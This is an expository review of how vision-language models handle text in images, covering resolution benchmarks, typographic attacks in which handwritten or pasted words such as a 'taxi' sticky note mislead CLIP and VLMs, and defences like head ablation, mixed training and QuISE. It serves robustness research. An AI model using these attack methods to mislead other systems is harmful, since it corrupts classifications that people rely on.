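Clavié and Brand (2025) introduced ReadBench in *TIL*. It converts the text of existing tests into page images and compares models' answers with their answers to the plain text. Gemini 2.0 Flash did about equally well with pages at 72 pixels per inch and at 300. A page at 72 looks blurry to people, but 12-point type is still 12 pixels high, twice the height of the letters in the reduced photo, and that was apparently enough for the model.

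*Fico* (Tu, Crispino and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on much denser pages, with documents of 8,000 to 64,000 text tokens. Performance fell sharply with tighter text or lower resolution. It fell less on general questions than on exact transcription, because small details disappear before the overall meaning does. So a model that summarises a scanned contract well may still get its figures wrong.

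ReadBench also found a problem that resolution doesn't explain. Most models did slightly worse when a single page of text was given as an image than when the same text was typed in, and all did much worse over many pages. But they failed on different questions. For more than a third of the questions, switching to an image changed the result in only one of nine models, and no question's result changed in more than seven. If the letters had been missing from the images, the models should have failed on largely the same questions, so much of the loss must occur inside the individual models.

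Average scores can also hide how badly a model does on one kind of damage. In *How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?*, Cheng, Wu and Chang (2026) tested 18 systems on 812 questions that require both reading and reasoning, using five distortions, including motion blur and misaligned colour channels, at three strengths each. Under whichever of these 15 conditions lowered its accuracy most, a system kept on average 83% of its clean-image accuracy for documents, signs and similar images, but only 68% for charts, tables and geometry diagrams.

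Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking had the highest accuracy on clean charts and diagrams, 78.2%, but its worst score was about 49%. Gemini 3 Flash started at 71.5% and never fell below about 61%. Using the lowest of 15 scores slightly exaggerates the damage, since one will be low by chance, but chance does not explain a 29-point drop. Asking models to reason step by step raised their accuracy on clean images but did not reliably keep their worst scores from falling. Reasoning happens after the image is encoded, so it cannot recover a digit lost in encoding.

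In a pilot study, pixelation reduced accuracy more than any of the other 17 distortions that Cheng and colleagues tried, by 46% on average. They left it out of the final test because it made the characters unrecognisable even at moderate strength. This was the right decision for a test of robustness, because no correct answer can be read from an illegible page.

### Text that models read only after shrinking

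*Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues, 2026) reverses the usual effect of resolution with Decoy-Bench, a set of 300 images that each contain two texts of the same length in the same place. Thin, sharp outlines form one text, and soft shading forms the other. Ten people and six models tried to read both, first at 512 by 512 pixels and then at 64 by 64. A text counted as read only if every character was right.

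| Reader and image size | Sharp text | Soft text |
|---|---|---|
| People, 512 pixels | 99.7% | 96.3% |
| Models, 512 pixels | 80.3–99.7% | 0–1.0% |
| People, 64 pixels | 0% | 98.7% |
| Models, 64 pixels | 0% | 93.7–100% |

The models included GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. Shrinking the image to 64 pixels removed the sharp outlines, and every model then read the soft text about as well as people did. The small image was made from the large one, so by the data-processing inequality the large one holds at least as much information about the soft text, but the models read that text only once the outlines were gone.

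A more detailed prompt hardly helped. It stated that there were two texts, described where each was, and included an instruction to attend to the shading as if the image were blurred. With this prompt, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite returned two texts for nearly every large image, but the second was almost always wrong. Models sometimes got a few letters of the soft text right and filled in the rest, but more often they wrote an unrelated phrase.

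People had no time limit and could sit as far from the screen as they liked, so they could blur the sharp text by squinting or leaning back. The models received one image at one size. Decoy-Bench also uses a single style of font designed to mislead machines, so it provides little evidence of how often ordinary pages cause the same failure. İncidelen and colleagues suggest looking for it in watermarks, stamps and archival documents.

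### Typefaces and small differences between images

A model can also read every word correctly and miss how it is printed. *Reading ≠ Seeing* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models with four-option multiple-choice questions about the font, size, style and colour of lines of text they were shown. Thirteen of the models identified the colour correctly at least 89% of the time. The best score for style (regular, bold, italic or bold italic) was 33.6%, compared with 25% for guessing. Models answered "regular" for most samples, whatever the true style.

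GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash did best with images at their original size, and worse when the researchers enlarged or reduced them. Training a small open model on 3,000 artificial examples raised its overall score, and it beat the best commercial model on font size, so the information about size was already available. Its score on font style barely improved. Zhou and colleagues suspect that current image encoders are poorly suited to recognizing style, because a stroke is bold only by comparison with the normal weight of its typeface.

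Comparing two images side by side tests fine detail more directly, and it lets researchers count both missed changes and false alarms. *DiffSpot* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of web page screenshots. A program changed one property of one element, such as its letter spacing or corner roundness, and the researchers kept the pair only if no pixel outside that element had changed. They made 3,900 such pairs and added 500 pairs of identical screenshots. Thirteen models had to say what had changed, if anything.

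| Model | Changes correctly identified | False reports on identical pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.7% | 1.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.4% | 12.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.2% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30.5% | 0.4% |
| InternVL3.5-30B | 4.2% | 0% |

InternVL3.5 comes close to the constant model described earlier. It makes no false reports because it reports almost nothing. Kimi K2.5 found more changes than Claude Opus 4.7 but also reported far more that did not exist. If we treat the two columns as hit and false-alarm rates, d′ is about 0.8 for Kimi and 2.2 for Claude. The comparison is rough because a hit requires naming the right change, while any reported change counts as a false alarm. Even so, Kimi's higher score in the first column does not mean it is better at detecting changes.

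No model identified as many as 23% of the smallest changes. But across the 13 properties, neither the number of altered pixels nor the distance between CLIP's encodings of the two images predicted how often models noticed a change. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 87% of changes that shifted whole rows of content, but the typical model found only 4% of changes in line spacing. The version of the largest Qwen3-VL model that reasons before answering found 19.3% of changes, while the version that doesn't found 5.1%. At least some of the detail missed without reasoning had probably reached the language model, which used it only when it reasoned first.

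*VDiff-Bench* (Wan, Zheng and Chang, 2026) tested 11 models on 1,756 multiple-choice questions about pairs of images. Three small open models scored 53–71% on changes such as a moved object or an altered word. On changes in noise, texture, lighting or overall colour, they scored 9–33% and chose "no difference" in 51–81% of cases. These are the changes developers most often use for augmentation, so the models may have missed them because they were trained to ignore them. To answer correctly, a model would have to stop ignoring such changes when a question makes them relevant.

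Some large models do well on the same four kinds of change. Kimi K2.5 scored 88.8% and Kimi K3 82.8%, but Grok 4.3 scored only 40.7%, with 5.3% on noise. Every pair in this test differs in some way, which favours models that tend to report a change. That tendency alone can't explain the Kimi models' scores, because a model that never chose "no difference" and guessed among the other three options would get 33%.

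### Higher resolution, zooming and other tools

Sending the image at a higher resolution is the simplest remedy, and the only one for letters that resizing has destroyed. However, doubling the width and height quadruples the number of tokens. ReadBench found that higher resolution stops helping once the letters are large enough. It also doesn't help a model that disregards bold type.

Zooming in takes fewer tokens when the area to zoom in on is already known. In the earlier example, the reduced photo takes about 730 tokens. A crop of 1,000 by 750 pixels from the original takes another 730 and shows the notice's letters at their full 24 pixels. Together they use about an eighth of the tokens needed for the whole photo at full size. But the crop covers only a sixteenth of the picture, so zooming in saves nothing if the model has to search every part. The model also has no reason to zoom in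 on something too small to see in the reduced photo.

*FocusVTC* (2026) trains a 9-billion-parameter model to read compressed pages this way, using higher resolution only where it is needed. The paper reports a better balance between compression and accuracy. It leaves for later work measuring answer quality together with the total resources an interaction uses, including those used to look again. Its roughly 29,400 training examples cover only some of the languages and layouts that would come up in use.

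On Decoy-Bench, the model needs a smaller image, so zooming in would not help. A system that can resize images could read the sharp text at 512 pixels and the soft text at 64. But it would first have to infer that there might be a second text, and at 512 pixels, models given no specific instructions usually reported only one.

Ordinary software can detect differences between two images much better than the models in DiffSpot. Zhang and colleagues' program compares the two screenshots pixel by pixel to check that a change is visible and confined to one element. The same comparison would detect all 3,900 changes and report none between identical images, and a model that can run code could use it. On real web pages, however, the program would also flag a reloaded advertisement or a page that had scrolled by one pixel, so the model would still have to decide which differences mattered.

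## How written words override what a picture shows

Small print can disappear before a model can use it. Large, clear writing can cause the opposite error, where a model may respond to text it should ignore. For example, CLIP classified an apple as an iPod when the only change to the picture was an added handwritten note.

Goh and colleagues at OpenAI described this kind of typographic attack in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021). The title refers to units inside CLIP that respond to one concept in several forms, including photographs, drawings and the written name. An attacker needs only a pen and some idea of which labels the model might choose from. (Writing in a picture can also contain instructions for a model to follow, which is a separate problem.)

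### Why CLIP mixes words with objects

Suppose one of CLIP's training pictures has the caption "a taxi outside the station". The image encoder can find the match by recognising the car or by reading the sign on its roof. Either way, training moves the numbers it produces for the picture towards those the text encoder produces for "taxi". Training rewards the match and does not push the network to keep recognising and reading separate. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, attribute typographic attacks to this entanglement of the two.

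As with the note on the apple, whether the writing matters depends on the question, but CLIP's image encoder doesn't receive one. It produces one encoding per picture, which has to work both for naming the object, where responding to the note is a false alarm, and for reading the note, where ignoring it is a miss.

### A test with 1,162 sticky notes

*SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) presents 1,162 photos that nine people took with nine smartphones. Each shows an object beside a sticky note with an unrelated English word or phrase, such as a clock beside a note that reads "taxi". The photos cover 660 kinds of object and 206 words or phrases, some relevant to driving, such as "pedestrian" and "no left turn".

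Every photo also has two edited versions. In the clean version, a patch of the note's own colour hides the word. In the synthetic version, the same word appears on the note in a standard computer font. The model has to choose between the object and the written word, so guessing would score 50%. Encoders such as CLIP receive the two options as candidate labels, and VLMs receive them as a multiple-choice question.

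| Model | Clean | Handwritten | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP, ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels | 99.2% | 33.9% | 26.4% |
| SigLIP, ViT-B/16 | 99.2% | 81.4% | 75.5% |
| LLaVA-1.6 7B | 97.5% | 58.4% | 61.5% |
| LLaVA-1.6 13B | 98.9% | 58.0% | 55.4% |
| LLaVA-1.6 34B | 99.0% | 84.9% | 85.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 97.2% | 58.1% | 64.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99.1% | 52.0% | 64.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 97.4% | 81.7% | 83.7% |
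| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% | 90.3% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% | 94.6% |

The CLIP encoder in the first row does much worse than guessing on the handwritten notes, which means it usually picks the written word. Across 99 encoders, accuracy fell by an average of 26 points with handwriting and 36 with the computer font, and larger notes lowered it more. The test is harsh because the written word is always one of the two options. In ordinary use, the list of labels might not include it.

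Most research on typographic attacks adds the words by computer, and Westerhoff and colleagues conclude that this is a good substitute for handwriting. For encoders, computer-added text is if anything a stronger attack. Among encoders that did well on the clean photos, handwriting succeeded on 359 photos on average, and the computer font also succeeded on 341 of those. For VLMs, handwriting and the computer font succeeded on similar numbers of photos, but the font succeeded on only 201 of the 325 photos where handwriting did. Synthetic images therefore give a fair estimate of how often handwriting will mislead a VLM, but they are a poor guide to which photos it will get wrong.

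### Training data, encoders and language models

The encoders' training data strongly affected their scores. One architecture, ViT-B/16, scored 88.7% on the handwritten notes after training on CommonPool, a collection of web images and captions. It scored 71.2% after training on a subset that OpenAI's CLIP had selected for similarity between image and caption. Westerhoff and colleagues suggest that the filter passed on CLIP's weakness. A likely reason is that CLIP gives high similarity scores to pictures whose visible text repeats the caption, so the filter keeps many images that an encoder can match to their captions by reading the text.

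Their full results include four encoders trained on data filtered in this way, with very different amounts of training:

| Training examples | Encoder | Clean | Handwritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 13 million | ViT-B/32 | 76.3% | 76.6% |
| About 128 million | ViT-B/32 | 91.3% | 90.7% |
| About 1 billion | ViT-B/16 | 98.5% | 71.2% |
| About 13 billion | ViT-L/14 | 99.5% | 57.6% |

The notes had almost no effect on the two encoders with the least training, presumably because these had not learned to read. Encoders with more training were better at recognising objects and also easier to mislead. The encoders also differ in architecture, so the amount of training may not fully explain these differences. Westerhoff and colleagues found no clear link between an encoder's size and its accuracy on images with notes, but encoders that cut the image into smaller patches were generally easier to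 mislead.

The VLM results show that an encoder's output still contains information about the object even when handwriting misleads the encoder. All three LLaVA models in the first table use the OpenAI encoder from its top row. That encoder alone chose the object in only 33.9% of the photos with handwriting, but LLaVA-1.6 34B chose it in 84.9%. The language model receives the photo only through the encoder, so the information about the object must have come from there. CLIP's own answer depends on a single summary of the picture, whereas LLaVA receives a separate token for each patch.

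Westerhoff and colleagues conclude that larger language models make VLMs less susceptible to misleading words in an image, but the evidence is uneven. LLaVA did no better with 13 billion parameters than with 7 billion, and Gemma 3 got worse between 4 and 12 billion before improving at 27 billion. Llama 3.2 Vision, with 90 billion parameters, scored 71.0%, well below the 34-billion-parameter LLaVA. The newest model tested, Claude Sonnet 4, dates from May 2025, so the scores are also weak evidence about current systems.

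In one small experiment, a more robust encoder did not help either. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaVA with an encoder whose accuracy falls by 25 points on the handwritten notes, compared with 65 for the original encoder. The new VLM scored 45.5% on them, while the original scored 54.7%. The new VLM was also worse on clean photos, and the researchers did not tune its training, so a more careful attempt might succeed. Adding "Do not get fooled by typographic attacks" to the question made little difference to the VLMs in the main test.

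Models can get better at reading text and at resisting misleading text together. The LLaVA version with a 34-billion-parameter language model was the hardest to mislead, and it also scored highest on TextVQA, a test of questions about text in photos. It scored 69.3%, while versions with smaller language models scored between 63.8% and 66.9%. Better reading doesn't guarantee robustness, though, because Westerhoff and colleagues cite another study that found the opposite relationship.

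### The look of a word and its meaning

A note that reads "taxi" could mislead an encoder through its meaning or through the shapes of its letters. Wang and Ma (2025), in *Textural or Textual*, separated these two effects using pairs of words. Some pairs, such as "couch" and "sofa", share a meaning but look different, while others, such as "horse" and "house", look alike but differ in meaning. At each layer, they measured the intrinsic dimension of the encodings (roughly, the number of independent directions in which they vary) and how well the encoder distinguished meanings.

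In the early layers, spelling and meaning competed. The later layers distinguished meanings better, but largely because they had become better at telling similar-looking words apart. Words separated clearly by meaning only in the final block, so for most of its depth the encoder treats a word mainly as a visual pattern. This gives some hope for a defence that disables the parts that respond to lettering, without knowing which words an attacker will write.

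### Finding the attention heads that carry text

Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) built such a defence for CLIP in *Dyslexify*. It relies on how a vision transformer gathers information. The transformer has tokens for the image patches and an extra class token that collects information from them. CLIP derives its encoding of the whole picture from the class token. Every layer has several attention heads. Each head assigns the tokens weights that add up to 1, then adds a mixture of their contents to the class token in those proportions.

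To find where written words enter the class token, the researchers took photos from 100 ImageNet classes and wrote the name of a wrong class at a random place on each photo. At every layer, they trained two linear classifiers, or probes, on the class token, one to predict the object and the other to predict the written word.

The object probe improved gradually across the layers. The word probe did poorly in the first half of the network, then improved abruptly and exceeded 99% accuracy at the last layer in every model tested. Attention steps raised the accuracy of both probes, while the processing steps between them tended to lower it, so the researchers looked for the source of the text information among the attention heads.

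They gave each head a score for how much it attends to text. For this they used 10,000 photos that originally contained little text and added words at the bottom centre, so they knew which patches contained writing. The score is

sum over all images of (attention from the class token to text patches / attention from the class token to all patches)

In the smallest model, ViT-B, most heads showed no preference for the text. A few, all in the second half of the network, scored more than two standard deviations above the average. The word probe's accuracy began to climb only after the layers that contain these heads. A high score doesn't prove that a head carries text, because the words were always at the bottom of the picture and a head that favours the bottom would also score well.

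The next stage deals with this by testing what each head does to the model's answers. It works through the heads from the highest score down:

1. Switch off the next head, in addition to those already chosen, by setting its contribution to the class token to zero.
2. If accuracy on the photos with misleading words does not improve, leave the head on and go to the next one. Stop after ten such heads in a row.
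3. If accuracy on ordinary photos is now at least 1 point below the original model's, stop.
4. Otherwise, keep the head switched off and continue.

The search needs labelled photos but doesn't change the network's weights. It switched off 4.5% to 10.1% of the heads, depending on the model.

A separate experiment tested whether these heads cause the errors. In each head, the class token can give some of its attention to itself, so it takes in less from the patches. The researchers set this share to a chosen value, α, and divided the remaining 1 − α among the patches in their original proportions. Raising α in the chosen heads made the written word a less likely answer, and lowering it made the word more likely. Because the effect ran in both directions, the experiment is good evidence that the word reaches the class token through these heads.

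The highest-scoring head in ViT-B seems to make a similar adjustment by itself. It attended more to the patches when a photo contained added text. It also responded strongly to some ordinary photos, in which the researchers found watermarks and copyright tags.

### What the defence gains and what it costs

The next table compares five encoders before and after the heads are turned off. The last column gives results from a reading test in which the encoder must match a picture of a word to the right entry in a short list.

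| Encoder | Heads switched off | Photos with misleading words | Ordinary photos | Word recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 8 of 144 | 46.9% → 66.8% | 74.4% → 75.0% | 55.5% → 25.0% |
| ViT-L | 29 of 288 | 51.9% → 72.2% | 79.8% → 79.5% | 65.8% → 35.5% |
| ViT-H | 24 of 384 | 54.1% → 75.3% | 83.7% → 83.4% | 63.5% → 51.3% |
| ViT-G | 29 of 480 | 46.7% → 68.8% | 83.2% → 82.6% | 65.1% → 51.4% |
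| ViT-bigG | 26 of 576 | 61.9% → 78.6% | 85.1% → 84.7% | 74.8% → 54.5% |

Accuracy on the photos with misleading words rose by 17 to 22 points, and every encoder lost less than 1 point on ordinary ImageNet photos. On three other attack sets, made mostly with sticky notes, accuracy rose by 9 to 31 points. Losses elsewhere were slightly larger. ViT-L, for example, lost 1.7 points at identifying aircraft.

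The defence made the encoders much worse at reading, as the last column shows, though the two middle columns show almost no downside. The encoders are less often misled by the word when the question is about the object, but they miss the word more often when the question is about it. Hufe and colleagues say these models are unsuitable for tasks that need text recognition.

ViT-L and ViT-H improved about equally at resisting misleading words, but ViT-L lost 30 points in word recognition and ViT-H lost 12. If robustness required giving up a fixed amount of reading ability, their losses should have been closer.

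Giving up a model's ability to read makes more sense when nobody needs it. Hufe and colleagues tested WhyLesionCLIP, a model that classifies photos of skin lesions, by adding misleading words to the photos. On one melanoma dataset, the words reduced accuracy from 84.1% to 62.1%. Turning off the chosen heads brought it back up to 81.4%, and accuracy on unaltered photos rose slightly, to 84.4%. The recovery was less complete on two datasets with seven or eight possible diagnoses. On one of these, accuracy fell from 35.7% to 19.5% and recovered to only 24.4%.

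Even in medicine, writing in an image is sometimes relevant. The researchers found that a related model for X-rays encodes text more strongly, perhaps because X-rays often carry markers such as "R" for the right side of the body. A model that ignored these markers could confuse left and right.

A much simpler defence, which runs a text detector on each picture and blurs any text it finds, did better on the main test. With blurring, accuracy on the photos with misleading words ranged from 68.5% to 80.8%, higher than Dyslexify's for all five encoders, and accuracy on ordinary photos stayed within 0.3 points of the original. Blurring takes extra computation for every picture, while the altered encoder takes no more than the original. Blurring also removes the text for every later use of the picture, including uses that require reading it.

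Dyslexify is also limited when the encoder is part of a VLM, because it protects only the class token and leaves the patch tokens unchanged. LLaVA and similar models pass patch tokens to the language model, so information about the written word can still reach it. Blurring avoids this problem because it changes the picture before the encoder receives it.

### Finding the heads without labels

Two papers from a group at the University of Virginia describe ways to find the same kind of heads without labelled photos. The method in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, July 2026) also requires no training. The November paper, which attributes the attacks to the entanglement of seeing and reading, trains auxiliary networks, but only on unlabelled images.

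Both papers address a weakness in Dyslexify's score. A head can attend to a patch with writing on it and pass on something other than the writing, such as its colour. The July method therefore considers what a head passes on as well as where it attends. It picks a random direction in the space of the head's outputs and asks how much more attention to each patch would strengthen the output in that direction. For patch j, the effect is

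Aⱼ(Vⱼ − F)

Here Aⱼ is the attention that patch j receives, Vⱼ is how strongly its content points in the chosen direction, and F is the average of these strengths, weighted by attention. The effect is positive if the patch contributes more than the average.

The researchers add words to the margins of unlabelled photos, so they know where the text is. For each of many random directions, they divide the average positive effect of a head's text patches by the sum of that average and the average for the other patches. The head's score is the mean of these ratios. Most random directions have no particular meaning, but the scores become stable when enough of them are used. The researchers then switch off heads that score more than one standard deviation above the others in their layer.

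This took 1,280 photos and less than a minute of computation for each encoder. The number of heads switched off mattered more than the exact threshold. In ViT-H, switching off the top 4 heads raised accuracy on one attack set from 53.4% to 66.5%, and switching off 15 raised it to 76.3%, so several heads must carry information about the text. Switching off 24 gave almost the same result as switching off 15.

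In November, Liu and colleagues replaced the random directions with learned ones. For each head, they trained a small network to split the head's output into many features, only a few of which are active for any one picture. This gives a second way to find text, the Clarity Score, which measures how similar the pictures that activate a feature are to each other. A feature for lettering scores low, unlike one for Siamese cats, because it responds to book covers, product labels and watermarks, which have little else in common.

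The table shows gains in percentage points, averaged over five encoders. The gains are relative to each paper's own starting accuracy, because the papers evaluated the test sets slightly differently.

| Method | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT | Ordinary photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyslexify, as first reported | +14 | +19 | +18 | −0.2 |
| July, random directions | +17 | +27 | +20 | −0.5 |
| November, Clarity Score | +15 | +37 | +16 | −1.1 |
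| November, text score | +16 | +30 | +17 | −0.4 |

The newer methods do better on Disentangling, but that set has fewer than 200 photos and PAINT has only 110. On RTA-100, which has 1,000, all four methods are within about 3 points of each other. The training in the November method has no consistent advantage over random directions. When that method was used with the Clarity Score, the largest encoder lost 3.3 points on ordinary photos, although the paper's abstract gives the loss as at most 1%.

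To check that the choice of heads matters, the researchers in the November paper switched off 20 random sets of late-layer heads in each encoder, each set as large as the one chosen with the Clarity Score. Switching off a random set changed accuracy on attacked photos by an average of −5 to +8 points, depending on the encoder. Switching off the chosen heads raised accuracy by 13 to 23 points and beat the best random set in every encoder, though by only 0.2 points in the largest.

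Another experiment supports Wang and Ma's claim that encoders respond largely to how writing looks. When the researchers scored the heads using scrambled letter shapes instead of real words, the ranking hardly changed in ViT-B (rank correlation 0.98) and remained similar in ViT-H (0.79). The defence should therefore work for words it was not built with. It may fail for writing that looks unusual, such as heavily distorted or very faint text, which the researchers did not test.

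Both papers also try to close the gap that Dyslexify leaves in VLMs. They set the chosen heads' output to zero for every token, including the patch tokens that go to the language model. This helped very little on RIO-Bench, a set of questions about photos with misleading text. In the July paper, average gains for seven VLMs ranged from 0.0 to 1.7 points, though Liu and colleagues call the gains substantial. In one comparison in the November paper, switching off random heads worked about as well as switching off the chosen ones on two of the three sets of misleading photos, and the researchers do not claim that their selection is better for VLMs.

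The November paper adds a gate to CLIP to reduce the accuracy lost on ordinary photos. The gate switches off a chosen head only when the head's output is unusually large compared with its output on text-free photos. With the Clarity Score, the gate cut the average loss on ordinary photos from about 1 point to 0.2, but accuracy on the attacked photos was 0.5 to 5.6 points lower than without it. The researchers set the gate's threshold by measuring accuracy on labelled attack photos, so this part of the method does need labels.

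The gate responds to text whether or not the user wants it read, so a photo of a street sign would probably trigger it just as a misleading note does. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that switching off these heads also impairs legitimate reading, but they leave measuring the loss to future work.

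## Ignoring misleading text without losing the ability to read

Switching off CLIP's text heads helps when a user asks what fruit is in the picture, but hurts when the user asks what the note says. A better defence would read text in an image when the question calls for it and ignore it otherwise, an ability that *Read or Ignore?* (Waseda, Yamabe and colleagues, 2025) calls selective text use.

Most tests of typographic attacks can't show whether a model uses text selectively, because their questions are only about objects. Text never helps in such a test, so a model that cannot read has an advantage over one that can. This is partly why blurring all text did so well on photos with misleading words. Waseda and colleagues argue that these tests have led researchers to favour defences that suppress reading, even though a self-driving car has to recognise pedestrians and read traffic signs in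 the same scene.

### One scene and two questions

Waseda and colleagues' test, RIO-Bench, asks about both the objects and the writing in each scene. Its photos and text questions come from TextVQA. Another dataset already lists the objects in the same photos, so the researchers could add an object question to each one. They then made copies with misleading text, which gives four conditions:

| | Original photo | Photo with misleading text |
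|---|---|---|
| Object question | Name the object | Name the object and ignore the added word |
| Text question | Read the writing | Read the original writing and ignore the added phrase |

There are 3,166 scenes for testing and 21,953 for training. The main object question is "Which object is present in the image?", with four options. The wrong options come from a tree of categories, so one is closely related to the right answer and the others less so. The misleading word is always one of the wrong options, so a photo of a fire hydrant might have "traffic sign" written on it.

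For the text questions, a language model writes a short, plausible but wrong answer, such as "11:00" when a clock shows 1:30. A program finds the writing that contains the correct answer and ranks the cells of a 7-by-7 grid by their distance from it. The wrong answer never goes in the nearest third, because even people might not know which text the question refers to. It goes in the middle third for the hard version of the test and in the farthest third for the easy version.

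For the text questions, a model gets full credit if at least three of ten people gave the same answer. The object questions have multiple-choice and open-ended versions. The figures below use the multiple-choice version because the open-ended score is harder to interpret. In the open-ended version, CLIP's text encoder finds the five object names most similar to the model's answer. The model gains a point if a correct name is among them and loses one if the misleading word is. Even a correct answer may therefore lose the point if the misleading word is closely related to it.

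### Prompting and two kinds of training

Waseda and colleagues compared three defences:

- Step-by-step prompting first asks the model to describe the picture's colours, shapes and composition, then to answer the question using that description.
- Ignore-text training uses 16,000 object questions about photos with misleading words.
- Mixed training uses 8,000 of those object questions and 8,000 text questions about photos with misleading phrases.

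Both kinds of training use LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights alone and trains small matrices added to them.

| Model and defence | Object question | Object question, misleading text | Text question | Text question, misleading text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, none | 92.5% | 68.3% | 54.5% | 49.7% |
| Step-by-step prompting | 94.6% | 78.7% | 50.5% | 46.2% |
| Ignore-text training | 96.8% | 97.6% | 15.3% | 12.0% |
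| Mixed training | 97.2% | 97.0% | 53.2% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, none | 96.1% | 72.4% | 84.0% | 78.9% |
| Step-by-step prompting | 96.2% | 64.0% | 72.1% | 70.3% |
| Ignore-text training | 97.9% | 98.7% | 68.5% | 60.9% |
| Mixed training | 98.1% | 98.7% | 84.1% | 85.1% |

Prompting raised LLaVA's score on the attacked object questions by ten points and lowered its reading score by four. It made Qwen3-VL worse at both. It also doubles the time a model takes to answer.

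After ignore-text training, LLaVA lost most of its ability to answer questions about writing. RIO-Bench's text questions reveal this loss, whereas on the object questions alone the training would look like the best defence for LLaVA. Some of the loss may come from a habit of naming objects, since the model saw only object questions in training. In one example, a smaller LLaVA with the same training answered "computer monitor" when the correct answer was the word "iMac".

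Signal detection theory gives a rough way to compare the two kinds of training. Count a correctly read text as a hit and a wrong answer to an attacked object question as a false alarm. For LLaVA, d′ is then about 0.6 before training, 1.0 after ignore-text training and 2.0 after mixed training. If ignore-text training had only raised the threshold for using text, the model's reading score would have fallen to about 8%, not far below the actual 15.3%. The same calculation for mixed training predicts about 10%, but the model scored 53.2%. So ignore-text training mostly moved the threshold, while mixed training made the model better at distinguishing when to use text from when to ignore it. The rates are crude because LLaVA can also fail a reading question by misreading the text rather than ignoring it.

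### Why the language model has to change

In another experiment, the researchers applied mixed training to only one part of a model. LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 97.8% on attacked object questions and 50.5% on reading when they adapted only its language model, close to the results of adapting the whole model. When they adapted only its image encoder, it scored 83.8% and 41.7%, compared with 73.7% and 49.5% before training. Because the first score rose while the second fell, this looks like another raised threshold. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, adapting the encoder alone slightly lowered the score on attacked object questions and left reading unchanged.

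These encoders, like CLIP's, never receive the question. Training can therefore change how much of the text an encoder passes on, but the change affects object questions and text questions alike. The language model receives the tokens and the question together. This may also explain why Liu and colleagues gained so little on RIO-Bench by switching off heads in the encoder. They tested only the benchmark's object questions, so the effect on reading is unknown.

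### What mixed training may have taught

Mixed training made the models better at separating RIO-Bench's two kinds of question, but they may not have learned to judge whether text is relevant. The object questions follow two fixed templates, one multiple-choice and one open-ended, while the text questions come from TextVQA and are more varied. A model could therefore learn to ignore text whenever it recognises a template, which would fail if a user phrased the question differently.

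The training and test pictures also come from the same program. It always draws the object words in one font, at 24 to 32 pixels and in one of eight bright colours. The phrases for the text questions are white with a black outline. The text added in RIO-Bench is always wrong, so a model could learn to distrust text that looks pasted on, without using the question at all.

The multiple-choice scores suggest another shortcut. A model that ignored the misleading word should do equally well whatever the word was. Before training, Qwen3-VL scored 76.8% when the word was distantly related to the correct object and 66.2% when it was closely related. After mixed training, it scored 98.3% with distant words and 99.4% with close ones, compared with 98.1% on the original photos. The model had probably learned that the written word is never the answer, so a close word let it rule out the most tempting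 wrong option. Four of the six models in the study did better with close misleading words than with no added text, so they were probably reading the word and using it.

An appendix reports two tests of whether the training carries over to pictures from other sources. The first, Typo-D, adds misleading words to pictures and gives the model two options. The second uses four sets of questions about diagrams, charts, documents and infographics, with no misleading text.

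| Model | Typo-D with misleading words, before → after mixed training | Diagrams and documents, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 62.2% → 91.7% | 29.0% → 29.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 48.5% → 62.5% | 32.7% → 30.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 73.9% → 98.0% | 85.1% → 84.7% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 58.5% → 96.9% | 53.6% → 72.9% |

The defence clearly works on misleading text that its own generator didn't produce, and it mostly preserves the ability to read. However, LLaVA-1.5-13B's gain came largely from questions about species, which resemble the object questions in its training. Its score on questions about colour fell from 60.0% to 57.4%. Step-by-step prompting worked better for this model, averaging 73.3%.

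The shortcut may affect Typo-D too. After mixed training, Qwen2.5-VL scored higher on pictures with misleading words (98.0%) than on those without them (94.5%). If the written word is the wrong option, as it usually is in such tests, a model that has learned to reject it can answer without recognizing the object. A more convincing test would sometimes make the added text correct, and would use similar wording for questions about objects and questions about text.

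### Replacing suspect words

Training requires access to a model's weights, which users of commercial models don't have. Lu, Yin and Huang (2026), in *QuISE*, edit the picture instead. They first examined what makes added text misleading, using 600 attacked pictures and two open VLMs. Accuracy was 57.1% with the attack text and 88.9% without it. Changing how the text looked, for example with mild blurring or another font, raised accuracy only to 64.6%. Removing the text or changing its meaning, for example by scrambling the letters, raised it to 86.6%. So a VLM's answer depends mainly on what the text says, although CLIP's encoder responds largely to the shapes of letters. In a second experiment, words unrelated to the question had little influence, whether or not they matched the picture.

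QuISE uses this finding as follows:

1. The VLM reads the text in the picture and selects any that could affect its answer. A separate text detector locates it.
2. For each selected piece of text, the VLM approves two replacement words that have nothing to do with the question or the picture.
3. Image-editing software makes two new pictures, each with a different replacement.
4. The VLM answers the question for both pictures. If it gives the same valid answer twice, QuISE returns that answer. Otherwise, it keeps the answer to the original picture.

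QuISE doesn't need to classify text as an attack in advance. Suppose a note beside a clock reads "taxi", and the two replacements are "theory" and "method". If the user asks what the object is, the VLM should answer "clock" both times, so QuISE returns "clock". If the user asks what the note says, the VLM should answer "theory" and then "method". Because these answers differ, QuISE keeps the original answer, "taxi".

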